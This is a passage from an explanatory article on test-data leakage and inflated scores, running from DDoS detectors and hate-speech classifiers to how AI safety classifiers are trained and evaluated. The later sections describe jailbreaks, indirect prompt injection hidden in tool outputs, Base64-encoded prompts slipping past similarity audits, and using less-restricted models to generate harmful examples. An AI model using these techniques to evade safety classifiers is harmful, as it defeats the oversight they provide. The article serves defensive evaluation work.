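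Deleting the addresses and times removes the most obvious clues, but an attack tool can leave traces in ordinary columns too. In the original CIC-IDS2017, the random forest distinguished leftover flows of different attacks partly by the TCP window size at the start of the connection and the smallest segment size. These values reflect how the tools were built, not the harm they do. Campos suspects something similar in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where his models recognised cross-site scripting surprisingly well. That attack is usually identified by the text of a web request, which flow data doesn't contain.

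Security researchers have known about such problems for years. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, with two reviewers reading each paper. They found that 90% of the papers relied at least partly on data that didn't represent the real problem, and 73% at least partly let models use information that wouldn't be available in practice. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. However, only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion, and the 73% includes many problems besides resampling, such as training on data from after the test period.

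Arp and colleagues also tested how hard it was to detect attacks in one intrusion dataset, a recording of the spread of Mirai, malware that turns household devices into a network for DDoS attacks. They compared Kitsune, a detector made of many small neural networks, with a rule that only checked whether the packet rate over ten seconds was outside its normal range. At one false alarm per thousand benign packets, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. All benign activity seemed to stop when the attack began, so the change in packet rate revealed the attack. A high score on that recording is therefore weak evidence that a complex detector is needed, or that it would detect an attack hidden in normal traffic.

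### From one network to another

If a model has learned the test bed, it should do worse on a different one. Campos trained binary detectors on the original CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then did the reverse, using only the columns and attack types that both datasets share.

| Training data | Test data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
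| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 |
| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 |

None of the six results is close to 0.99, although the same institute made both datasets with largely the same attack tools. The random forest's lower precision on the 2017 data is mostly due to the class mix. Its false positive rates were similar in both directions (about 11% and 8.5%), but attacks made up 58% of the 2018 test data and only 20% of the 2017 data. XGBoost's false positive rate differed much more, from almost zero in one direction to about 21% in the other.

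The random forest trained on 2017 data scored 0.776 on the 2018 data, about the same as the best model in the holdout test within the 2018 data (0.767). In this case, performance on a new network was no worse than performance on a new attack on the same network. The transfer results also come from the uncorrected datasets, whose errors may account for some of the loss.

Evidence from real traffic is more limited. Alnahari and Ahmad (2025), in *How existing machine learning models for DDoS detection differ in performance*, report about 99% accuracy for a random forest on two laboratory datasets and about 92% on traffic that reached their own server over 28 months. But they labelled the server traffic by its request rate, counting one request per second as benign and 70 or more as an attack, and discarded everything in between. The 92% therefore measures how well the model reproduced that rule,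 and it isn't known how many of the flagged records belonged to real DDoS attacks.

### What oversampling can and cannot explain

On CIC-IDS2017, plain classifiers reach an F1 of 0.997 to 0.999 with a random split and no resampling, so oversampling before the split can add at most a few thousandths to a similar score. On CIC-DDoS2019, Alemayehu and colleagues missed very few attacks without using synthetic rows or a random split. A DDoS paper that reports 99.9% on either dataset may have oversampled before the split, but a score that high is possible without doing so.

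Oversampling before the split could matter more for rare classes. Engelen and colleagues' random forest detected only 11% of the cross-site scripting flows and 45% of the botnet flows in the original CIC-IDS2017, even with a random split. If a study applies SMOTE to that version and reports near-perfect recall for those attacks, having related flows in both the training and test sets is a less convincing explanation on its own, and it is worth checking whether SMOTE came before the split. The same applies to benign traffic, which is the rare class in CIC-DDoS2019.

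## The same error in hate speech detection

Nobody seems to have measured this error on DDoS traffic, but two research groups have done so for classifiers of abusive posts. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, wanted to know how well two leading detectors would work on new data. The detectors had reported F1 scores of about 93% and 94%. When Arango and colleagues read the code, they found that both had used test data in training, one of them by oversampling before the split. (They published an extended version in 2021, with added experiments in English and Spanish.)

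Both detectors used a public collection of about 16,000 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither. By late 2018 some of the tweets had disappeared from Twitter, and Arango and colleagues could recover 14,949, of which 4,839 (32%) were sexist or racist.

### Tripled posts

In *Deep Learning for Detecting Cyberbullying Across Multiple Social Media Platforms*, Agrawal and Awekar (2018) trained neural networks on these tweets and on posts from two other sites. Bullying posts were the minority class on all three sites, so Agrawal and Awekar tripled the number of bullying posts. The table shows the bullying-class F1 for a network that reads each post word by word in both directions.

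| Data | Bullying posts | F1, original data | F1, tripled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring (questions and answers) | 825 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Twitter, racism | 1,937 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Twitter, sexism | 3,117 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 13,590 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Agrawal and Awekar concluded that oversampling can solve the imbalance problem. They wrote that they had replicated the posts "in the training data", which would have been the correct method. But their code tripled the posts in the whole dataset before splitting it.

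Arango and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rule that calls a test post hateful if the same post is also in the training set. They estimate that the rule would find 38% of the hateful test posts, because with a 15% test set, 38% of tripled posts have copies on both sides of the split. The estimate is too low because nearly all of the other 62% have all three copies in training and never appear in the test set. Each hateful test row has two other copies, and the chance that at least one is in training is 1 − 0.15², so the rule would find about 98% of hateful test rows without learning anything about hate.

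Emmery and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, independently found the same error after failing to reproduce the benefit of oversampling. They compared the bullying posts in the training and test sets and found that every one in the test set was also in the training set. When they reran the original code with oversampling moved after the split, most of the benefit disappeared. They wrote to Agrawal and Awekar in March 2019, but by October they had received no confirmation and the public code was unchanged.

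### Features learned from the test tweets

The other detector did not use oversampling. Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets*, built it in two stages. They first trained a neural network to label tweets, which also produced an embedding for each word, a list of 200 numbers that represents it. They then averaged the embeddings of the words in each tweet and trained boosted decision trees on the averages.

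They cross-validated only the trees. The network had already trained on every tweet and its label, so the embeddings carried information about the test labels. For instance, if a rare word occurred only in one sexist test tweet, training would have pushed its embedding towards "sexist" before the trees were tested on that tweet.

Arango and colleagues first reproduced both published results. They then corrected the faulty step in each system, left all other settings unchanged, and reran ten-fold cross-validation.

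| F1 (%) | Agrawal and Awekar, tripled before the split | Tripled after the split | Badjatiya and colleagues, embeddings from all tweets | Embeddings from training tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.4 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Racist | 95.4 | 75.0 | 94.0 | 70.2 |
| Sexist | 94.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 60.9 |
| Macro F1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 93.1 | 73.1 |

The correction removed the advantage of the two-stage design. Its F1 score was 80.7% when averaged across classes and weighted by class size, the method Badjatiya and colleagues used. They had reported 80.4% for the neural network alone and 81.6% for a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

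For the tripled posts, roughly 12 points of the 15-point fall come from the copies and 3 from the changed class mix. Tripling raised the share of hateful tweets in the test set from 32% to about 59%. The corrected precision and recall imply that the same model would have had a macro F1 of about 82% on that mix.

Oversampling after the split may still have helped a little. The corrected F1 scores for racism and sexism are 5 and 10 points above those Agrawal and Awekar reported without oversampling, though the two sets of runs used slightly different networks and numbers of folds. In Emmery and colleagues' tests on nine datasets, however, oversampling raised the F1 of a similar network on four and lowered it on five. On Formspring, F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.40, a much smaller gain than the rise from 0.44 to 0.90 in the original paper.

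### A few authors wrote most of the hate

Even the corrected scores may be too high, because very few people wrote the hateful tweets. Eight users wrote all the racist tweets, and one of them wrote 96%. Another user wrote 44% of the sexist ones. (Arango and colleagues give these shares as more than 90% and 40% elsewhere in the paper.) Together these two people wrote about 65% of the hateful tweets. A random split puts some of each person's tweets in the training set and some in the test set, much as it divides the flows from a single DDoS attack.

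A model can therefore score well by recognising an author's habits or favourite subjects. According to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), most of the sexist tweets were about an Australian television show and most of the racist ones were anti-Muslim.

Arango and colleagues imagined a classifier that only recognises the two most prolific users. It labels every tweet by one of them racist, every tweet by the other sexist, and all other tweets harmless. They put its macro F1 at 87%. Their percentages give about 84% (87% is the average weighted by class size), but both figures are higher than the corrected scores of the two real detectors.

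They then retrained both detectors on splits that kept each user's tweets entirely in either the training set or the test set. They averaged the results over three such splits and merged the racist and sexist labels into one hateful class.

| No shared users | Recall for hateful tweets | F1 for hateful tweets | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and Awekar | 3.5% | 6.7% | 34.9% |
| Badjatiya and colleagues | 15.4% | 23.5% | 43.9% |

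Labelling every tweet harmless would have given a macro F1 of about 32% on these splits, so Agrawal and Awekar's network had learned almost nothing that helped it classify tweets by new authors.

These splits are a severe test, and the fall isn't due to author recognition alone. In one split, nearly all the hateful training tweets came from three people. In another, the test set included the most prolific sexist author, who wrote 44% of the sexist tweets, so the training data lacked those tweets. The most prolific racist author was always in the training set, which left almost no racist tweets to test on. A model could fail on these splits because it had relied on recognising authors, or because three people's tweets are too narrow a sample of hate to learn from.

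### Tests on another dataset

Arango and colleagues also trained both detectors on the full Twitter collection and tested them on 9,000 tweets from SemEval 2019, a competition on detecting hate against immigrants and women. Both had a macro F1 of about 47% and found only about 13% of the hateful tweets. Copies can't have inflated these scores, because the test tweets came from a different collection.

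To reduce the influence of prolific users, they capped each user at 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. The new collection was half as large (7,006 tweets), but training on it raised the macro F1 on SemEval to 51.6% for Badjatiya and colleagues' detector and 54.1% for Agrawal and Awekar's.

The F1 for hateful tweets rose much more, from about 21% to 53% and 62%, but this exaggerates the improvement. Flagging every SemEval tweet as hateful would give an F1 of 59%, and Agrawal and Awekar's network came close to doing that, with a recall of 87% and a precision of 48%.

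In cross-validation with no users shared between the training and test data, the new collection gave macro F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8%. These scores may still be inflated because all 1,430 added tweets were hateful, so a model could get them right by recognising which dataset they came from.

Researchers can split data by author only if they know who wrote each post, and public datasets often omit this. The SemEval organisers declined to share user information, citing privacy law and arguing that detection should focus on language, not users. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) used the same datasets and counted 443 users with at least one hateful tweet in the original collection and 734 in the capped one.

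### Separating the three causes

The corrected scores above are for three classes, but the tests without shared users had two. The figures are easier to compare if the two hateful classes in the corrected results are merged, using their precision and recall to calculate the merged scores.

| Macro F1 (%) | Agrawal and Awekar | Badjatiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, three classes | 94.5 | 93.1 |
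| Corrected, three classes | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Corrected, two classes (calculated) | about 83 | about 78 |
| No shared users, two classes | 34.9 | 43.9 |
| SemEval, two classes | 47.2 | 47.5 |

Oversampling before the split added 15 points to Agrawal and Awekar's score and nothing to the other system's, which gained 20 points from learning features from the test tweets. Putting each user's tweets in only the training set or the test set then lowered the scores by about 48 and 34 points. Those drops are larger than the gain from either coding error, but they also reflect the narrow training data and a different class mix. If Agrawal and Awekar had oversampled correctly, they would have reported about 80% and still greatly overestimated how well their network would do on tweets by new users.

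### Resampling and augmentation since then

Several later studies report resampling only the training data, and their scores are lower. *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020) applied SMOTE to the training folds in five-fold cross-validation. The paper says that all its F1 scores would have to exceed 0.8 before the classifiers were ready for real use.

*A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2024) provides the best measurement of what correct oversampling achieves. It compares ten existing remedies for imbalance by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, on eight datasets. Copying minority posts in the training set raised the average macro F1 from 74.02% to 74.64%. The gain was small but appeared in seven of the eight datasets. Replacing words in minority posts with a language model's suggestions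 lowered the average slightly, to 73.92%.

Agrawal and Awekar stated that they resampled only the training data, so such a statement doesn't prove that a study avoided the error. Dadvar and Eckert (2018) repeated their experiments in *Cyberbullying Detection in Social Networks Using Deep Learning Based Models*. They also described tripling the bullying posts in the training data, and they reported a significant improvement on every dataset. If they too tripled the posts before the split, they would have reproduced the error along with the result.

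*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) raises similar doubts, although it states that SMOTE and text augmentation were applied only to training data. The augmentation swapped in synonyms, added typing errors and paraphrased posts until the classes were balanced. On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, it raised the accuracy of a simple word-frequency classifier from 89.7% to 98.2%, and its macro F1 from 55.8% to 98.2%.

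The 98.2% accuracy and 98.2% macro F1 can't both come from a test set with the forum's natural class mix. Only 11% of the sentences are hateful, and at that share a classifier with 98.2% accuracy can have a macro F1 of at most about 96%. Accuracy and macro F1 are also identical for this classifier on the study's other three datasets, as they would tend to be on balanced test sets.

The validation method may explain the jump. Nge and colleagues write that they evaluated the standard form of this classifier by ten-fold cross-validation within the training data. If they augmented that data before dividing it into folds, they would have tested the classifier on reworded versions of its own training sentences, even though they left the separate test set unaugmented. Their five larger language models didn't show the same jump, and four of them lost accuracy on Stormfront after augmentation. This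 explanation is an inference from the published scores, and the code could show a different one.

Rewording and generating posts are now standard remedies for class imbalance, as copying is. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, lists translation into another language and back, paraphrasing, and generation by large language models. All of these methods can leak test data into training. For example, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) translated hateful posts into languages such as French, German, Russian and Persian and back. This produces a close paraphrase of each post, which shouldn't be in the training set if the original is in the test set.

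When posts are generated from a prompt, the examples in the prompt play the same role as SMOTE's parent rows. *LLMs-Integrated Automatic Hate Speech Recognition Using Controllable Text Generation Models* (2026) generated sentences from 5,945 hateful ones, with two examples in each prompt. It then trained on the generated sentences and tested on the original dataset. Unless the test sentences were excluded from the prompts, the training data contains variations on them.

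Two other recent designs make this less likely. *ToxiGAN* (2026) keeps half of the real training set and replaces the other half with synthetic posts, so the additions stay within the training data. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write hateful posts about 34 identity groups as invented personas. They selected 67,000 samples for training and tested how well the resulting detectors generalised across datasets.

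Testing on other academic datasets may still overstate a detector's performance. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on random samples of tweets from a single day and found that academic datasets greatly overestimate performance on such samples, especially in non-European languages.

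## How AI safety classifiers are trained when harmful examples are scarce

A safety classifier labels users' prompts to a language model, or the model's responses, as harmful or acceptable. Some also check AI agents, in which a language model uses tools such as email or a file system. Harmful examples are scarce here too, because most users ask for harmless things and well-behaved models rarely give harmful answers. To get more, the developers of the systems below mostly have language models write new examples instead of copying or blending existing ones.

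### Where the harmful examples come from

Developers collect some training examples from existing sources. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for finance, medicine and law on 56,653 examples, of which 36,746 came from existing sources (8,859 from real chatbot use and 27,887 from datasets that people wrote). The examples from real use include 270 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Choi and colleagues took only a sample of the real conversations, a form of undersampling, and used labels from OpenAI's moderation tool to balance harmful and harmless ones.

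Developers also create new examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen Team did this for Qwen3Guard, its family of classifiers. The team divided its safety policy into narrow categories, collected a few seed prompts for each, and had language models write more prompts like them. To vary the results, the team required particular keywords, such as the names of different explosives. It also wrote pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Finally, it translated the material into 15 more languages.

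Models with safety training tend to refuse to write harmful examples. To generate harmful responses, the Qwen3Guard developers used a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant, and Choi and colleagues used an older model that complied more readily. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic recommends filtering the output even of "helpful-only" models, because they sometimes refuse or go off topic. It also recommends checking that automatically generated jailbreaks produce harmful responses, since training on weak attacks can make a classifier worse.

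For agents, developers have to generate whole sequences of actions. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a generator that writes records in groups of four. The first record shows an agent doing something unsafe. The next two begin the same way but diverge at the risky step, where the agent refuses in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. The fourth shows the same tools in harmless use. The generator produced 10,815 usable records, of which 2,908 (27%) were unsafe, close to the one in four expected from this design.

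### Balancing the classes without SMOTE

There is no sign that any of these systems uses SMOTE or copies rows before a split. SMOTE creates new examples by averaging numeric values, which can't be done with the text of two prompts.

SMOTE could work on embeddings of whole prompts, though. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (*Reflex-Guard*, 2026) turned each prompt into 384 numbers and trained seven standard classifiers on them, including logistic regression, random forests and nearest neighbours. But they chose a balanced set of prompts and added class weighting for four of the classifiers.

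The table compares five systems. The fifth, CHILLGuard, screens Chinese text and comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*.

| System | Examples | Class balance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | More than 1.19 million for training | Ratio of safe to unsafe adjusted by sampling |
| CHILLGuard | 405,007 for training | 32.6% unsafe, after rewriting real prompts |
| ExpGuard | 56,653 for training | Real conversations sampled for balance |
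| Reflex-Guard | 30,568 in the whole dataset | Balanced by design, plus class weighting |
| StepGuard | 7,000 for training | 50% unsafe, from a pool with 27% |

StepGuard's training data would fail the counting test used earlier for DDoS papers. It has about 3,500 unsafe examples, but the pool it came from has only 2,908 unsafe records. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. Half of the training examples are whole records and half concern a single step, so one record may have supplied several examples. Reusing records this way wouldn't inflate the test scores, because the tests come from other datasets.

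The class mix affects how strict a classifier is. The Qwen3Guard developers found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, compared with an equal mix, made their model accept some borderline cases that it had previously called unsafe. They used this to create a third label. They trained a strict and a loose model on each half of the data, applied them to the other half, and marked the examples on which the two disagreed as "controversial". (Their description of the strict model says that it had extra safe examples, which contradicts their own finding and is probably a slip.)

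Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of balancing the classes. After a first round of training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, their model labeled too many safe examples as unsafe, so it needed to improve on the safe class. In the second round, which used reinforcement learning, they weighted each example by the batch size divided by twice the number of examples of its class in the batch. In a batch of 100 with 25 safe examples, each safe example would have a weight of 2 and each unsafe one 0.67. A second factor gave more weight to whichever class the model was getting wrong more often.

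| Method | Safe cases correct | Unsafe cases correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 69.3% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no balancing | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| Safe examples oversampled to 70% | 84.5% | 76.2% | 81.4% |
| Fixed class weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.8% |
| Weights that follow the errors | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.2% |

The last four methods are within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. Oversampling and fixed weights mainly changed the balance between false alarms and missed attacks. Similarly, correct oversampling raised the average score on abusive posts by less than a point.

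### Ten rewrites of one prompt

Like reworded hateful posts, rewrites of one seed prompt can leak test data into training, even if the seed itself isn't in the dataset.

Suppose a developer has 200 seed prompts, half of them harmful, and a language model writes ten versions of each. The table compares two ways of putting 20% of the 2,000 versions in the test set, either selecting versions individually or keeping all versions of a seed together.

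| | Split by row | Split by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewrites | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Test rewrites | 400 | 400 |
| Seeds represented in the test set | about 179 | 40 |
| Average number of relatives in training per test rewrite | 7.2 | 0 |
| Test rewrites with at least one relative in training | practically all | none |

If each seed has k rewrites and a share t of the data goes to the test set, the chance that a test rewrite has at least one other rewrite of the same seed in training is about 1 − t^(k−1). At t = 0.2, this is 80% for two rewrites per seed and 96% for three. With three rewrites, the formula becomes 1 − t², which is also the chance that a SMOTE row in the test set has a parent in training.

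For example, a classifier might recognise 98% of harmful rewrites from seeds it has trained on and 80% of those from new seeds (these figures are invented). Its measured recall would then be 98% if the data were split by row and 80% if they were split by seed. The 80% figure is the better guide to how the classifier will do on a request nobody has thought of yet.

The test set also contains little independent evidence, because its 200 harmful rewrites come from only 20 harmful seeds. If the rewrites of each seed are all caught or all missed together, the standard error of the 80% score is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for 200 unrelated prompts. Writing more versions of the same seeds does not make the score much more reliable.

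How much the classifier gains from relatives depends on how they were made. A rewrite can be much further from its seed than a SMOTE row usually is from its nearer parent. Relatives can also have opposite labels, which never happens with SMOTE. If a developer put "How to make a bomb" in training and "How to make a cake" in the test set, a classifier that gave each prompt the label of its nearest neighbour could get the second wrong. The same could happen with StepGuard's safe and unsafe records that share a beginning. Relatives are therefore most likely to inflate scores when they all have the same label, as rewrites of one harmful request normally do.

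### Rewritten prompts on both sides of a split

CHILLGuard comes closest to this example. Yu and colleagues obtained 46,742 real prompts from institutions' working systems. They kept 3,697 in the dataset and used the rest only as seeds for rewrites. A language model disguised the harmful prompts with homophones, cultural allusions, irony or academic framing, and reworded the harmless ones. This produced 109,312 rewrites. Of these, 77,351 are in the training set and 31,961 are in the test set, where they make up 62% of the total.

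Yu and colleagues removed exact duplicates, balanced the split across 31 categories of harm, and report that no sample is in both sets. They don't say whether they kept all rewrites of a prompt in the same set. Two rewrites of one prompt are different samples, so they could be in different sets even if no sample is in both.

There are about 2.5 rewrites per seed. If the split was random and put 29% of the rewrites in the test set, a test rewrite would have another rewrite of the same seed in the training set 71% of the time for seeds with two rewrites and 91% of the time for seeds with three. If the split kept all rewrites of a seed together, both figures would be zero.

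One experiment gives a rough idea of how much this could affect the scores. With prompt rewriting, F1 on this test set rose from 85.3% to 89.8% for the largest model and from 75.8% to 82.7% for the smallest. The models may have learned to recognize disguised prompts, as intended, or they may have benefited from training on prompts related to those in the test set. Only splitting the data by seed could distinguish between these explanations.

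Related prompts created by rewriting can't explain all of CHILLGuard's advantage. Even without the rewriting, the largest model scored 8 points higher than the best competitor, a version of Qwen3Guard, and it also led models of similar size on five public sets of Chinese prompts. However, the training and test sets may also contain prompts based on the same social media posts. A language model wrote 40,920 training prompts and 18,600 test prompts by lightly editing posts retrieved from social media, and Yu and colleagues don't say whether one post could be used for both sets.

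The later stages of their training follow the safer order, adding new prompts only after the train-test split. A second model writes four new versions of each training prompt, without using the test set. But if the training set already contains prompts related to test prompts, this step adds more of them.

### Ten prompts per technical term

ExpGuard's specialised data starts from technical terms instead of seed prompts. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 terms from Wikipedia, such as "shell company" and "insider trading", and generated ten prompts per term, for a total of 26,460. After filtering, 22,182 prompts were left, which became 19,907 training examples and 2,275 test examples.

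Choi and colleagues don't describe splitting the prompts by term. An average of eight prompts per term survived the filters, so if the split was random, nearly every test prompt would share its term with prompts in the training set. These prompts would be less closely related than rewrites are, because prompts about one term can ask quite different things. Both harmful and harmless prompts deal with sensitive terms, so the label can't be inferred from the term alone. But with a random split, the test would measure how well the classifier judges new questions about terms in its training data, not how well it handles new terms.

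The filters remove the most similar prompts. Choi and colleagues deleted 3,011 near-duplicates, prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to that of another prompt. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a value of 1 means the directions are identical.

When Choi and colleagues left the specialised data out of training, the F1 for prompts on their own test set fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, while the average on public tests fell only from 85.7% to 85.1%. The classifier could have produced this pattern by learning about finance, medicine and law, or by learning about the particular terms in the test. The dataset is public, so anyone could find out which by matching the test prompts to their terms.

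Another filter may have made the test easier. Three language models assigned each prompt to one of 13 categories of harm or called it harmless, and Choi and colleagues discarded the 1,267 prompts on which no two models agreed. They did this before splitting the data, so the test set lacks these prompts too. Running SMOTE-ENN before the split also removes hard cases from the test set, but removing them is easier to justify here because a prompt that three models classify in three ways may have no reliable label. The filter removed only 4.8% of the prompts overall and 8.3% in medicine.

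### Tests from other sources

Most of these developers also test on datasets that other people made, which is the best protection against testing on examples closely related to the training data. Qwen3Guard and StepGuard rely mainly on such tests.

The protection fails if the training and test data come from the same source. Choi and colleagues compared their dataset with three existing ones, again with a similarity threshold of 0.9. They found that 5.1% of it closely resembled WildGuardMix, 5.7% SALAD-Bench and 18.6% BeaverTails, which draws on the same older collection of conversations as ExpGuard. They ran this check to show that their data was new rather than to look for leakage, and it doesn't show how many of the matches are in the parts used for testing. BeaverTails is one of their tests, but the overlap had no obvious benefit, since ExpGuard's F1 there was 81.8%, below the 84.1% of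 WildGuard, an earlier classifier.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't describe any check for overlap between the training data and the public tests, or the source of the seed prompts. If some seed prompts came from public safety datasets, prompts closely related to test prompts could have entered training. Four of the Chinese tests are translations of English ones, so good results in both languages are less independent than they look.

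The Qwen3Guard developers made their own Chinese test about politically sensitive topics. Their largest model had an F1 of 88.6% on the test's prompts, and the best competitor had 48.3%. The gaps were much smaller on the public English tests. The gap on the Chinese test may be larger because the other classifiers weren't trained to flag such topics, or because the test resembles Qwen3Guard's training data. The published description isn't detailed enough to tell.

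The test labels influenced Qwen3Guard's headline scores in another way. The model can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), and its published average uses whichever mode scored higher on each test. For the largest model on English prompts, this average is 90.0%, while using one mode throughout gives 86.2% or 86.3%, slightly less than the 87.0% of a competitor, PolyGuard. Choosing the mode after seeing the test scores added almost 4 points and is a form of tuning the threshold on test data, although the tests follow different policies and a real operator would choose a mode to suit its own.

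### StepGuard's similarity audit

Zheng and colleagues searched their training data directly for examples similar to their test cases. For each case in five public tests of agent safety, they found the most similar example in the 3,000 training examples of the first round and in the 4,000 of the second. They compared embeddings of the users' instructions, of the tool descriptions, and of both together, and counted the test cases whose closest match had a similarity below 0.90 and below 0.80.

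The table gives separate results for instructions and tools. Where the two training sets differ, it shows the one with more overlap.

| Test | Highest similarity of an instruction | Instructions below 0.90 | Instructions below 0.80 | Tool descriptions below 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 0.85 | 100% | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 0.89 | 100% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| ATBench | 0.92 | 99.7% | 76.1% | 80.1% |
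| R-Judge | 0.83 | 100% | 92.9% | 71.3% |
| ASSE-Security | 0.89 | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |

Near-copies of the instructions are therefore rare. Only ATBench has any instructions at or above 0.90, and Zheng and colleagues followed its list of risks when they generated their data. StepGuard did worst on ATBench, with an accuracy of 71.2%, so the resemblance doesn't seem to have helped much.

The audit also shows why separate tests matter. The average similarity between a training instruction and the nearest different instruction in its own set was 0.78 or 0.83, while the averages for the five public tests were between 0.64 and 0.74. A test set drawn at random from the generated records would probably have been much closer to the training data than any of the public tests.

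The tool descriptions overlapped more, so Zheng and colleagues removed the 186 of 3,000 examples whose tools had a similarity above 0.90 to any tool in the tests, then retrained the first-round model. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, and average F1 hardly changed. On TS-Bench-Harm, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 71.4%.

If shared tools had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered the average. The test is fairly good evidence, though Zheng and colleagues compared only one training run of each version, left in tools with similarities between 0.80 and 0.90, and didn't repeat the test for the second round. They retrained the model because, as they note, similarity can't show whether an overlap affects performance.

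### What embedding similarity can miss

Choi and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.90, but with a different embedding model, and two models can give the same pair of texts quite different similarities. No TS-Bench-Harm instructions count as having a related example in StepGuard's training data at 0.90, but a quarter would if the threshold were lowered to 0.80.

A similarity audit could also miss an encoded copy of a training prompt. Ahmed and colleagues found that prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, resembled harmless content in their embedding model until decoded. CHILLGuard's homophones and allusions might have a similar effect, since they are meant to hide what a prompt has in common with its seed.

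An audit can also find overlap only in the text it compares. In 63% of the records that StepGuard's generator produced, the risk is an indirect prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The generator puts this instruction in the tool's output, never in the user's request. Zheng and colleagues compared only requests and tool descriptions, so their audit didn't cover it. Two records could contain almost the same attack and still look unrelated because one user asked about a calendar and the other about an invoice.

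Developers who generate their own data know which seed, term or source text produced each example. If they keep that information with the data, they can check exactly whether examples from the same source appear on both sides of a train-test split, without relying on similarity. They need similarity audits mainly for tests that other people made, where no such record connects the test examples to the training data.

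## Testing safety classifiers on data from new sources

In use, a safety classifier has to judge prompts from people whose writing wasn't in its training data. A random split doesn't measure how well it will do this, because the training and test prompts come from the same collections. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is a more direct test. The researcher keeps one source dataset out of training, tests the classifier on it, and repeats this for every other source.

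*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares the two kinds of test on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, and the benign ones range from general-knowledge questions to office emails. The main classifier is a linear probe, which uses logistic regression to label each prompt from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally (4,096 of them for Llama-3.1-8B).

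### The drop under whole-dataset holdout

Fomin ran the comparison with four language models.

| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, whole-dataset holdout | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row would give 16.9.) For Llama, the probe ranked 0.4% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% under holdout. Testing on a separate set from the same sources gave an AUC of 0.997, so that would not have revealed the problem either.

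The next table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on each source when Fomin held that source out of training. For the six sources with official test sets, the last column shows the probe's accuracy when it had trained on other prompts from the same source. The table has 17 rows because he merged one very small dataset into Mosscap.

| Source | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy, source held out | Accuracy, source in training |
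|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% | |
| jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| safeguard | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% | |
| deepset | 546 | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% | |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% | |
| yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% | |
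| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | 400 | 100% | 42.8% | |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% | |
| Enron emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
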